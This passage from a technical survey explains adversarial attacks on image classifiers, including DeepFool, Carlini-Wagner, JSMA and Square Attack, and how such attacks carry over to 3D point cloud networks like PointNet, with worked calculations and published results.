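The distances are useful for comparing models. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights. The average change per pixel needed to defeat the classifier rose from 0.062 under the weakest penalty to 0.14 under the strongest, but the error rate on unaltered test digits also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

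### DeepFool and the distance to a boundary

L-BFGS is slow. For one CIFAR-10 network it took more than 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) took about one second. DeepFool is an untargeted attack that starts from a case that can be solved exactly.

Suppose a linear classifier has two classes and chooses between them by the sign of f(x) = w · x + b. The boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0, and the shortest way to reach it is to move at right angles to it:

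δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>

The length of this step is |f(x)| / ‖w‖<sub>2</sub>. For the weights (0.5, −1.0, 0.25) from the earlier linear example, the L2 norm is √1.3125 ≈ 1.146, so an input with a score of 0.6 is 0.6/1.146 ≈ 0.524 away from the boundary. The step (−0.229, 0.457, −0.114) lowers the score by exactly 0.6.

Under the L∞ norm, the attacker changes every input by the same amount, and the distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 0.6/1.75 ≈ 0.343. The step is (−0.343, 0.343, −0.343). Its largest change is smaller than before, but its Euclidean length is greater, at 0.594.

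A deep network has a curved boundary, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats. For a single input, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. With f(x) = x² − 1 and a start at x = 2, the true boundary is at x = 1:

| Step | x | f(x) | Slope | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.25 |
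| 2 | 1.25 | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 1.025 |
| 3 | 1.025 | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 1.0003 |

The steps approach the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1.02. In this example, that moves x across the boundary to about 0.98.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class by dividing the gap between that class's score and the predicted class's score by the norm of the difference between their gradients. It then steps towards the nearest boundary, which may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. For example, a class that trails by 2 is 0.5 away if the gradient difference has norm 4, while a class that trails by 1 is 1.0 away if the norm is 1.

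The table gives the average length of the perturbation as a fraction of the length of the image, with the time per image.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS (Szegedy and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (0.22 s) | 0.13 (0.05 s) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | no result |

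The comparison with FGSM is a little unfair because FGSM is designed to keep the L∞ norm small, while the table measures L2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also gave FGSM one ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, so it changed the easier images more than necessary. The comparison with L-BFGS is fairer, and DeepFool's main advantage over it is speed.

DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation either. Each step moves to the nearest boundary of the current approximation, but a longer first step might have led to a smaller total perturbation.

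### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty formulation and looked for a better loss. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max<sub>i≠t</sub> Z(x′)<sub>i</sub> − Z(x′)<sub>t</sub>, −κ )

where Z(x′)<sub>i</sub> is the logit of class i. The inner difference measures how far the target class trails its strongest rival. With κ = 0, f reaches zero as soon as the target draws level, and from then on the optimiser only has to shorten the perturbation. With κ = 5, it keeps pushing until the target leads by 5, which gives a more confident wrong answer.

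Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses on MNIST, each with randomly chosen target classes. The logit difference succeeded every time, with an average L2 norm of 3.47. The same difference computed on probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its perturbations were about a quarter larger on average.

A loss based on probabilities is hard to optimize because the softmax is nearly flat when the network is confident. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient for such a loss of about one millionth near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to get the search moving therefore makes the loss overwhelm the distance term later. Logits change roughly in proportion to the distance travelled towards the adversarial example, so one value of c can work throughout.

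#### Choosing the constant

In this version c multiplies the loss, whereas in the 2013 version it multiplied the distance. A larger c now favours changing the label. Suppose the attacker can change one pixel by δ, and the target trails by 2 − 4δ. The optimiser minimises

δ² + c · max(2 − 4δ, 0)

For c below 0.25, the minimum lies at δ = 2c. With c = 0.1, the pixel changes by 0.2 and the target's score is still 1.2 too low, so the attack fails. At c = 0.25, the pixel changes by 0.5 and the target's score ties with the leading score. Raising c further doesn't move the minimum in this example. But in a deep network, a large c makes the first steps follow the direction that closes the gap fastest, and the search can end with a larger perturbation than necessary.

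Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, raising c after a failed attempt and lowering it after a successful one. When comparing losses, they tried 20 values of c for each example and ran 10,000 optimiser steps for each value. The smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best found for any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

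#### Keeping the pixels valid

An optimiser can push a pixel below 0 or above 1. Clipping it after every step interferes with optimisers that remember earlier steps, because the pixel is no longer where the optimiser left it. Carlini and Wagner instead optimise a new variable w for each pixel value and set

x<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub> = ½(tanh(w<sub>i</sub>) + 1)

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 for any w. For example, a pixel of 0.95 corresponds to w ≈ 1.47. If the optimiser raises w to 3, the pixel rises only to about 0.998.

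The change of variables is the best-known detail of the attack, but it seems to matter less than the loss. With the logit loss and random targets, ordinary clipping after each step gave an average norm of 3.41, slightly better than the 3.47 from the change of variables.

Pixel values in an image file must also be whole brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner round the result, and if rounding undoes the attack, they search for a nearby valid image by changing one pixel at a time. This search never failed in their experiments. Rounding rarely undoes an FGSM attack, because its changes are usually much larger than one level.

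#### Results, and a disagreement about DeepFool

For untargeted attacks on Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner report an average L2 norm of 0.32 for their attack and 0.91 for DeepFool. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, found instead that DeepFool had the smaller median perturbation on Inception v3, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. They ran both attacks from public code and left the Carlini and Wagner attack at its default settings. The ranking probably depends on such choices and on whether one compares means or medians.

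The same paper reports that DeepFool needed about 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes, which compute gradients, per image on ResNet-50. The Carlini and Wagner attack needed about 16,000 of each, but it allows targeted attacks and control over how confident the network is in the wrong answer.

### Why defensive distillation failed

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack partly to test defensive distillation, which had seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defence changes the softmax by dividing every logit by a constant T, the temperature:

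p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub>/T</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub>/T</sup>

The defender trains a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100, and records its output probabilities for the training images. The defender then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets T back to 1 when using it.

Dividing the logits by 100 during training forces the network to make them about 100 times larger than usual to reach confident answers. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Without the division at test time, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, and attacks that rely on it stop at the starting image. Croce and Hein later found the same rounding problem in PGD.

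The loss is computed from the logits, before the softmax, so the attack still has a gradient to follow. It succeeded on every image. The table gives the average perturbation for random targets with the L2 attack and the versions for the other two norms.

| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
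| Pixels changed (L0) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Largest change (L∞) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Distillation increased the L2 norm of the perturbations on CIFAR-10 by about 80%, to 0.60, which is still small. The defence stopped none of these attacks, although it had earlier appeared to stop nearly every attack.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) had already broken defensive distillation with a weaker fix in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They shrank the inputs to the softmax before computing gradients and made two other small changes to a standard attack, which then reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels. Vanishing gradients don't fully explain why attacks fail on distilled networks, though, because FGSM still failed after the same correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why.

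### The saliency map attack

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which is designed to change as few pixels as possible, by any amount each. The Jacobian is the table of gradients showing how each input value affects each class score.

For each pixel i, let α<sub>i</sub> be the rate at which the target class's score rises as the pixel gets brighter, and let β<sub>i</sub> be the total rate for all the other classes. The saliency of the pixel is

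S<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> · |β<sub>i</sub>| if α<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0 and β<sub>i</sub> ≤ 0, and S<sub>i</sub> = 0 otherwise

A pixel scores highly if brightening it raises the output for the target class (α > 0) and lowers the combined output for the other classes (β < 0). Few pixels meet both conditions alone, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs, adding the two α values and the two β values. In their example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, so it fails the second condition, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6, so it fails the first. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which meets both conditions and gives a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

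The attack sets the best pair of pixels to full brightness, recomputes the gradients and chooses the next pair. It stops when the network outputs the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches the limit. On MNIST, with a limit of 14.5% of the pixels, it succeeded 97.1% of the time and changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. A version that darkened pixels succeeded 64.7% of the time.

These changes are easy to see, so Papernot and colleagues asked people recruited online to read the digits. The participants read 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly and about 90% of digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed. Above that level, accuracy fell to 71%.

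Searching over pairs becomes impractical for large images. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, but a 299 × 299 colour image has about 36 billion pairs of values, and Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet. Their own L0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change. It runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel whose change contributed least, and repeats these steps until the L2 attack fails. For random targets on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, against 45 to 56 for two versions of JSMA. On ImageNet, it changed about 410 of the 89,401 pixels.

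### Estimating gradients from scores

All the attacks so far are white-box. A black-box attacker who sees the class scores can still estimate a gradient by altering an input slightly and measuring how the scores change.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates the gradient one input value at a time and passes the estimates to an attack of the Carlini and Wagner type. A complete gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image takes 301,056 queries if the attacker compares the scores just above and just below each value, and an iterative attack needs a new gradient at every step. ZOO therefore updates only randomly chosen values, favouring the important ones, and searches a lower-dimensional space.

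Natural evolution strategies (NES), the technique in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), changes all the values at once in random directions. The attacker measures how fast the score rises along each direction, multiplies the direction by that rate, and averages the results. Take a score with the weights (0.5, −1.0, 0.25) again, which the attacker doesn't know, and four directions:

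| Direction | Rise in score per unit | Direction × rise |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | −0.25 | (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25) |
| (1, 1, −1) | −0.75 | (−0.75, −0.75, 0.75) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 1.75 | (1.75, −1.75, 1.75) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 1.25 | (1.25, −1.25, −1.25) |
| Average | | (0.5, −1.0, 0.25) |

The average recovers the weights exactly because the errors from these four directions cancel. NES draws its directions from a normal distribution, so the errors cancel only approximately. Although this saves no queries with three inputs, it saves many with 150,528, because an attack needs only a rough gradient, which takes far fewer queries to estimate. The attacker then uses the estimate in an ordinary gradient method such as PGD.

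Estimated gradients, like real ones, work poorly if a defence makes the scores flat around the image. The differences between scores are then close to zero, so the estimate is mostly noise.

### Random search with Square Attack

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced, uses the scores without estimating a gradient. Its L∞ version works as follows:

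1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in a stripe up or down by ε at random.
2. Choose a random square in the image, and shift each colour channel inside it to either +ε or −ε from the original.
3. Query the model. Keep the change if it reduced the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat from step 2 with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

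In a 224 × 224 image, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink to about 3 by the end of a 10,000-query run. Nearly every pixel value stays at the edge of its allowed range, so the attack always uses almost the full perturbation budget.

Square changes suit convolutional networks because their filters process small square patches, and a filter can respond most strongly when its whole patch lies inside the changed region. If the attacker changes 36 pixels, a 6 × 6 square fully contains 16 different 3 × 3 patches, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 × 18 strip contains none. On ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares, 93 with rectangles, and 339 with the same number of randomly scattered pixels.

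Andriushchenko and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Bandits is a gradient estimator, and SignHunter searches for the sign of each gradient entry in smaller and smaller blocks. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack, with the failure rate in brackets.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
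|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

Square Attack needed a median of one query on VGG-16, so the initial stripes alone were often enough to fool the network. This was an easy setting, because the networks had no defence and ε = 0.05 is almost 13 brightness levels. The L2 version is harder because it can only strengthen one part of the perturbation by weakening another. It failed on 7.1% of the images for Inception v3.

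Square Attack can also do better than a white-box attack when gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues used an L2 budget of 2.5 to attack the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ perturbations. PGD with 100 random starts left the network's accuracy at 36.0%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

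Many deployed systems return only a label. A small change to the image then usually produces no response at all, which leaves the attacker without differences to measure. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues avoids the problem by starting from an image that the model already gets "wrong". For an untargeted attack this is random noise, and for a targeted attack it is a real picture of the target class. Each round then has two moves:

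1. Take a random step that keeps the distance to the original image the same, and check that the label is still wrong.
2. Take a small step towards the original, and check again.

If either check fails, the attacker goes back and tries another random step. Close to the boundary, about half of the sideways steps should leave the image misclassified, so the attack shortens its steps if fewer succeed and lengthens them if more do. In one targeted example, the attack took about 10,000 queries to turn a picture of a Dalmatian into what a person would call a tiger cat, while the model still labelled it a Dalmatian.

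The Boundary Attack's final perturbations are about as small as those from white-box attacks. On ResNet-50 the median squared change per value was 1.0 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, against 2.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for the Carlini and Wagner attack and 0.75 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for DeepFool. But the attack needed 1.2 million queries per image to get there. That count isn't directly comparable with Square Attack's 73 queries, because Square Attack uses the classifier's scores and stops at the first success within a fixed perturbation budget. The Boundary Attack also needs far fewer queries if the attacker only wants a change that people won't notice.

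The Boundary Attack also broke networks protected by defensive distillation, which has no effect on labels. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrities. Those models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise.

Later work cut the number of queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) estimates the direction of the boundary from labels. As *Back in Black* (2021) describes the procedure, the attacker adds noise until the label changes, then uses binary search between the noisy image and the original to find a point on the boundary. The attacker probes random directions around that point, weights each by −1 if the label is right and +1 if it is wrong, and averages them, much as NES does with scores. The average direction leads away from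 the correct class. The attacker takes a step that way, returns to the boundary and repeats.

Attacks usually compare two directions by using binary search to find the boundary along each, which takes several queries every time. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of these queries by testing both directions at the same distance. If only one changes the label, its boundary must be closer, and the attack doesn't need its exact position.

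Square Attack, one of the query attacks, is still regularly used in 2026 as part of AutoAttack. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) also includes it in tests of a new kind of network that learns the functions on its connections. Smallest-change attacks have a smaller role in current tests of defences, which mostly measure robust accuracy under a fixed perturbation budget. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, only FAB seeks the smallest change.

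### Which parts depend on the input being an image

The Carlini and Wagner loss uses only logits, so it works for any classifier that produces them, and the search for c works with any distance measure. The change of variables suits values with fixed limits, such as pixels or voxel occupancy, but point coordinates have no natural limits of 0 and 1. The final rounding is a larger obstacle because on a binary grid it can undo the whole attack, as it does for a small sign step.

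DeepFool, like the sign step, can move points but not add them. It also enlarges its perturbation by 2%, which produces values that a binary voxel grid doesn't allow.

JSMA may suit voxels better than photographs, since setting a pixel to full brightness corresponds to filling an empty cell. However, the gradient measures the effect of a slight increase in occupancy, so it may mispredict the effect of filling the cell completely. A search over pairs of cells would also have to consider about 364 million pairs in a 30 × 30 × 30 grid. For point clouds, the attacker would need another rule for how far to move each point, because coordinates have no equivalent of full brightness.

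NES estimates gradients using small changes in every direction, so it works on coordinates but not directly on a model that accepts only full and empty cells. Square Attack depends most heavily on the image grid. Its stripes and squares work well because they are made of neighbouring pixels, which convolutional filters process together. A cube of cells is the obvious equivalent in a voxel grid, but a point cloud has no grid on which to draw one.

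The Boundary Attack needs only the classifier's predicted labels. It moves gradually from one input to another, which works for photographs because every blend of two photographs is a valid image. A blend of two binary voxel grids has partly filled cells wherever the grids differ, and to blend two point clouds, the attacker must first match the points in one to the points in the other.

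## Moving the points of a point cloud

Moving points is the closest 3D equivalent of changing pixel values. The attacker computes how fast the loss rises as each point moves along each axis, instead of as each pixel's brightness changes. For a cloud of n points, the gradient is a list of n vectors with three numbers each. Each vector gives the direction in which moving that point raises the loss fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction.

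A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, while a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many. Small changes to every coordinate therefore add up to a smaller change in the score. In the earlier linear model with weights of size 0.01, the attacker would have to change each coordinate by 0.19 to move the score as far as changing every image value by one brightness level did. A change of 0.19 is easy to see on an object of radius 1. This is only a rough guide, because a point cloud network may have much larger gradients than an image network.

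### How far each point moves

Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, tried the standard image attacks on PointNet and PointNet++. They considered three rules for turning the gradient g into a step:

- **Sign rule.** Every coordinate changes by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is FGSM without any alteration.
- **Per-point rule.** Every point p travels a distance ε along its own arrow, so p′ = p + ε · g<sub>p</sub>/‖g<sub>p</sub>‖<sub>2</sub>.
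- **Whole-cloud rule.** The perturbation of the entire cloud has length ε, so x′ = x + ε · g/‖g‖<sub>2</sub>. Points with longer arrows travel further.

In this example, point A has the gradient (3, 4, 0) and point B has the gradient (0.3, 0.4, 0). The gradients point the same way, but A's is ten times as long. In the table, ε is 0.05 for the sign and per-point rules and 0.071 for the whole-cloud rule, which gives the same total length as the per-point rule.

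| Rule | Change to A | Distance A moves | Change to B | Distance B moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | (0.05, 0.05, 0) | 0.071 | (0.05, 0.05, 0) | 0.071 |
| Per-point | (0.03, 0.04, 0) | 0.050 | (0.03, 0.04, 0) | 0.050 |
| Whole-cloud | (0.042, 0.056, 0) | 0.070 | (0.004, 0.006, 0) | 0.007 |

The whole-cloud rule puts nearly all of the budget on A, where it has the most effect. In the linear approximation, this rule raises the loss by 0.355, compared with 0.275 for the per-point rule.

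The whole-cloud rule also creates outliers, because points with longer arrows move farther. Liu and colleagues used ε = 1 for this rule. If all 1,024 arrows have the same length, each point moves 1/32, or about 0.03. If one arrow is ten times as long as the others, its point moves 0.30 while the rest still move about 0.03. On an object of radius 1, that point is visibly separated from the surface. A pixel can't do this, because its place in the grid is fixed and its value must stay between 0 and 1. *PWAVEP* (2026), a paper on defending point cloud networks, reports that the early adaptations of FGSM and PGD had high success rates but produced conspicuous outliers detached from the object.

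In preliminary tests, Liu and colleagues found little difference between the three rules' success rates after repeating the step several times. They concentrated on the per-point and whole-cloud rules because the sign rule, the default on images, allows so few directions of movement. But Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, found that dividing the gradient by its length gave a stronger attack and steadier progress than taking its sign.

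### Clipping, surface projection and saliency

Liu and colleagues tried two ways of making the moved points less conspicuous. The simpler one, norm clipping, limits each point's movement to the average distance between neighbouring points in the original cloud. If that average is 0.04, a point that had moved 0.30 goes back to 0.04 from its starting position, in the same direction. (Their formula actually rescales every displacement to exactly this length, including shorter ones, although they describe it as a limit on large perturbations.)

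Gradient projection is stricter and needs the original mesh. Each point came from a triangle on the object's surface, with a corner t<sub>1</sub> and a unit vector n at right angles to it. The attack removes the part of the movement that leaves the triangle's plane:

p<sub>proj</sub> = p′ − n [n · (p′ − t<sub>1</sub>)]

For a tabletop at height 0, the attack projects a point that has moved to (0.03, 0.04, 0.05) onto (0.03, 0.04, 0). If the projected point lies outside the triangle, the attack moves it back to the edge. The altered cloud then covers the same surface as the original, and only the local density of points changes. A point on a small triangle can hardly move, so the attacker's freedom depends partly on how the designer divided the surface into triangles.

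Their saliency attack adapts JSMA to point clouds. It is untargeted and moves one point at a time instead of brightening pairs of pixels. For each coordinate, it compares the gradient of the correct class's score with the summed gradient of all the other scores. If the two have opposite signs, the coordinate adds the product of their magnitudes to the point's saliency. Otherwise it adds nothing. In each of ten iterations, the attack picks the point with the highest total saliency and moves it by 0.5 along each axis, in the direction that favours the other classes.

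Each such move covers a distance of about 0.87. Moving ten different points would give a perturbation of length 2.74, close to the average of 2.6 that Liu and colleagues measured. The attack therefore changes at most 1% of the points, but it moves them by most of the object's radius.

### What the direct translation achieved

Liu and colleagues attacked only clouds that the network had classified correctly. They used all 40 classes of ModelNet40. Because even people struggle to tell some of these apart, such as chairs and stools, they also used a set of 16 classes with clearly different shapes. The table gives untargeted success rates, except for the last column, which gives the average L2 norm of the perturbation on PointNet with 16 classes.

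| Attack | PointNet, 40 classes | PointNet, 16 classes | PointNet++, 40 classes | Average L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-cloud rule, one step | 58.8% | 39.8% | 36.5% | 1.0 |
| Whole-cloud rule, 10 steps | 90.1% | 74.2% | 96.4% | 0.6 |
| The same with norm clipping | 77.0% | 45.2% | 91.2% | 0.4 |
| The same with surface projection | 26.0% | 4.3% | 24.5% | 0.2 |
| Per-point rule, one step | 40.0% | 14.1% | 31.0% | 1.2 |
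| Per-point rule, 10 steps | 88.1% | 64.5% | 96.6% | 0.7 |
| Saliency attack, 10 moves | 56.4% | 40.9% | 9.8% | 2.6 |

Repeating the step helps the attack as much as it does on images, and also produces smaller perturbations. Single-step attacks fool PointNet++ less often than PointNet, but ten-step attacks fool it more often, so its more complex design does not protect it in general.

Surface projection is the least visible of these attacks. It succeeds 26.0% of the time on ModelNet40 but only 4.3% of the time on 16 classes with distinct shapes, so most of its successes on ModelNet40 were probably swaps between similar objects. A larger ε doesn't help much. The success rate on ModelNet40 levelled off at 30% to 40% for both networks, presumably because the points can't move beyond their triangles.

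The saliency attack's success rate drops from 56.4% on PointNet to 9.8% on PointNet++. Liu and colleagues think that PointNet++ can ignore a point that has moved a long way because it groups points with their near neighbours before combining the groups. PointNet takes the maximum in each channel directly over all the points, including the distant one.

A targeted version of the ten-step whole-cloud attack made a 16-class PointNet predict the chosen class 79.6% of the time, with an average confidence of 97.0% in those wrong predictions. This took an ε of 5, five times the value used in the untargeted attack.

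### Shifting points with the Carlini and Wagner loss

These attacks look for the largest rise in the loss within a budget. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, instead looked for the smallest shift that produces a chosen label. They noted that an earlier direct use of an image attack, by Su and colleagues, had not been effective against PointNet, and they started from the stronger Carlini and Wagner attack. Point i moves from x<sub>i</sub> to x<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub>, and the attacker solves

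minimise max( max<sub>i≠t</sub> Z(x′)<sub>i</sub> − Z(x′)<sub>t</sub>, 0 ) + λ · ‖x′ − x‖<sub>2</sub>

where Z(x′)<sub>i</sub> is the logit of class i and t is the target. Apart from the unsquared norm, this is the image attack with κ = 0. The constant λ multiplies the distance instead of the loss, so a larger value favours a smaller shift over a changed label. Xiang and colleagues ran ten steps of binary search on λ for each example and kept the smallest successful perturbation.

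Very little had to change for 3D, and the attack doesn't need the tanh substitution that keeps pixels between 0 and 1.

Xiang and colleagues took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest classes in ModelNet40 and tried to get each object misclassified as each of the other nine classes, which gives 2,250 pairs of object and target. The attack succeeded on all of them. The L2 norm of the perturbation averaged 0.303 overall, 0.087 for the easiest pair of classes and 0.467 for the hardest.

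A perturbation with a norm of 0.303, spread evenly over 1,024 points, would move each point by 0.0095, about 1% of the object's radius. The attack instead concentrates the movement in a minority of the points. About 80% of the points moved less than 0.005, and most of the others moved less than 0.03. These figures fit a simple estimate in which a fifth of the points share the whole perturbation equally and each moves about 0.02. In the published pictures of a bottle, the altered clouds are nearly indistinguishable from the original.

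The result is much stronger than Liu and colleagues' 79.6%, although the classes differ and the optimisation takes far longer than ten gradient steps. By the end of 2018, a white-box attacker could make PointNet output any of these ten labels for any of the test objects, so later attacks could not improve on the success rate, only on the size or visibility of the change or the computation needed to find it.

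### Why many points have a zero gradient

So many points stay put partly because of PointNet's max pooling. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to a point's coordinates is a product of three derivatives: the loss with respect to the pooled features, the pooled features with respect to the point's own features, and those features with respect to its coordinates. In max pooling, a maximum changes at the same rate as its largest input and is unaffected by small changes in the others, so its derivative is 1 for the point that supplies the maximum and 0 for every other point. A point that supplies none of the maxima therefore has a gradient of zero.

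In the earlier example with two channels, point A supplied the first maximum, B supplied the second, and C supplied neither. If the loss rises by 2 for each unit increase in the first pooled feature and falls by 3 for each unit increase in the second, the gradient for A is 2 times the gradient of A's first feature, and the gradient for B is −3 times the gradient of B's second feature. The gradient for C is zero, even if C's features depend strongly on its position.

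Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks*, prove that with N points and F channels, at least N − F points have a zero gradient when N is larger than F. With 2,048 points and 1,024 channels, at least half of the points have no gradient for an attacker to follow. With 1,024 points, the proof doesn't guarantee any such points, but one point usually supplies the maximum in several channels, which leaves other points without a gradient. *Learning to Sample* (2018) counted an average of 429 critical points out of 1,024 for the basic PointNet on the ModelNet40 test set, so about 58% of the points have no gradient.

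Liu and colleagues found a similar effect. Their per-point rule moves each point by 0.05, so if every point moves, one step should have an L2 norm of 0.05 × √1,024 = 1.6. The measured average was 1.2, which corresponds to about 576 moving points. This count is higher than 429, perhaps because the full PointNet has alignment networks, which give some additional points a gradient.

Repeating the step moves more points. When a critical point moves, its feature in some channel may fall below another point's. The other point then supplies the maximum and receives a gradient at the next step. In *Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), an iterative gradient attack on PointNet changed 670 of 1,024 points. PGD changed 1,003, presumably because its random start also displaces points without a gradient.

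The gradient describes only very small movements, so it misses some useful large ones. Qi and colleagues mapped where a point can go without affecting PointNet's output. They passed the points of a cube around the object through the network and kept every position whose features stay at or below the existing maximum in all channels. A non-critical point that leaves this region raises at least one maximum and may change the label, but the gradient at its starting position doesn't show this.

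In networks that share information between neighbouring points, such as DGCNN, a point can influence the output through its neighbours even if it supplies no maximum itself. DGCNN also averages features over all points as well as taking the maximum, so every point has some effect. Levi and Gilboa still found low gradients in the less distinctive parts of a shape, such as the base of an aeroplane's wing. But even a low gradient is enough for an attack that uses only its direction, and in Tang and colleagues' experiments the iterative attack on DGCNN changed all 1,024 points.

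### Attacks that move only a few points

If a minority of points determines the output, an attacker may need to move only some of those points. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) introduced an attack that jointly chooses which points to move and how to move them, while keeping the number of points small. The attack chooses points without first identifying PointNet's critical points, but about half of the points it chose were critical, and about 80% were close to a critical point.

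*Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attack that moves only one point. It succeeded 98.7% of the time against a PointNet with max pooling. But the point had to move a long way, so anyone looking at the cloud would probably notice it. The average Hausdorff distance between the original and altered clouds was 0.864.

Tang and colleagues looked for points whose combined effect is larger than their separate effects suggest. Their attack first ranks the points by the length of their gradients and keeps the top 256 as candidates. It then builds a group one point at a time, adding a candidate only if the attacker's loss remains convex in the positions of the group, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. It checks this with the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which measures how moving one point changes the effect of moving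 another. Finally, it optimises the shifts of the chosen points as Xiang and colleagues did.

The theory behind the selection contains a slip. Tang and colleagues define points as cooperative if the loss for a weighted combination of their movements is higher than the weighted average of the separate losses, but convexity guarantees that it is no higher. The selection rule still makes sense because the attack minimises this loss, so a lower value helps the attacker.

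The cooperative attack succeeded on every ModelNet40 object tested, moving an average of 34 points on PointNet and 62 on DGCNN. The minimal attack from 2020 moved 36 points on PointNet and succeeded 89.4% of the time. On DGCNN, it moved 138 and succeeded 73.6% of the time. The cooperative attack needed fewer points on two newer designs than on DGCNN: 52 on a transformer network, which weighs the influence of points on one another, and 49 on Mamba3D, which processes the points as a sequence.

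Moving fewer points means moving each one further. When the attack moved only two points, it still fooled PointNet 87.8% of the time. The perturbation had an L2 norm of 0.449, or about 0.32 per point if both points moved the same distance. With 34 points, the norm was 0.521, or about 0.09 per point on the same assumption.

It isn't clear how much of this success comes from cooperation between points. Tang and colleagues found that their step-by-step selection performed almost identically to a search using the full Hessian, but they did not compare it with taking the 34 points with the longest gradients.

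### Weighted gradients, adaptive steps and subsets

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, returned to the plain iterative attack and changed how it sizes its steps. Many attacks move every point by the same amount at each step and use the same step size for every object. Chen and colleagues argue that this distorts points that barely affect the output, and that some objects need larger changes than others. Their first attack, WAAttack, updates each point by

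p<sub>i</sub> ← p<sub>i</sub> − η · ω<sub>i</sub> · n<sub>i</sub>

where n<sub>i</sub> is a direction of length 1, η is the step size and ω<sub>i</sub> is the point's weight. The loss is an untargeted version of the Carlini and Wagner loss, which measures how far the correct class leads, so the attack moves downhill. The weight is the length of the point's gradient divided by the largest single coordinate in the whole gradient. For the points A and B above, that largest coordinate is 4, so A has a weight of 5/4 = 1.25 and B has a weight of 0.125. With the initial step size of 0.007, A moves about 0.009 and B about 0.0009.

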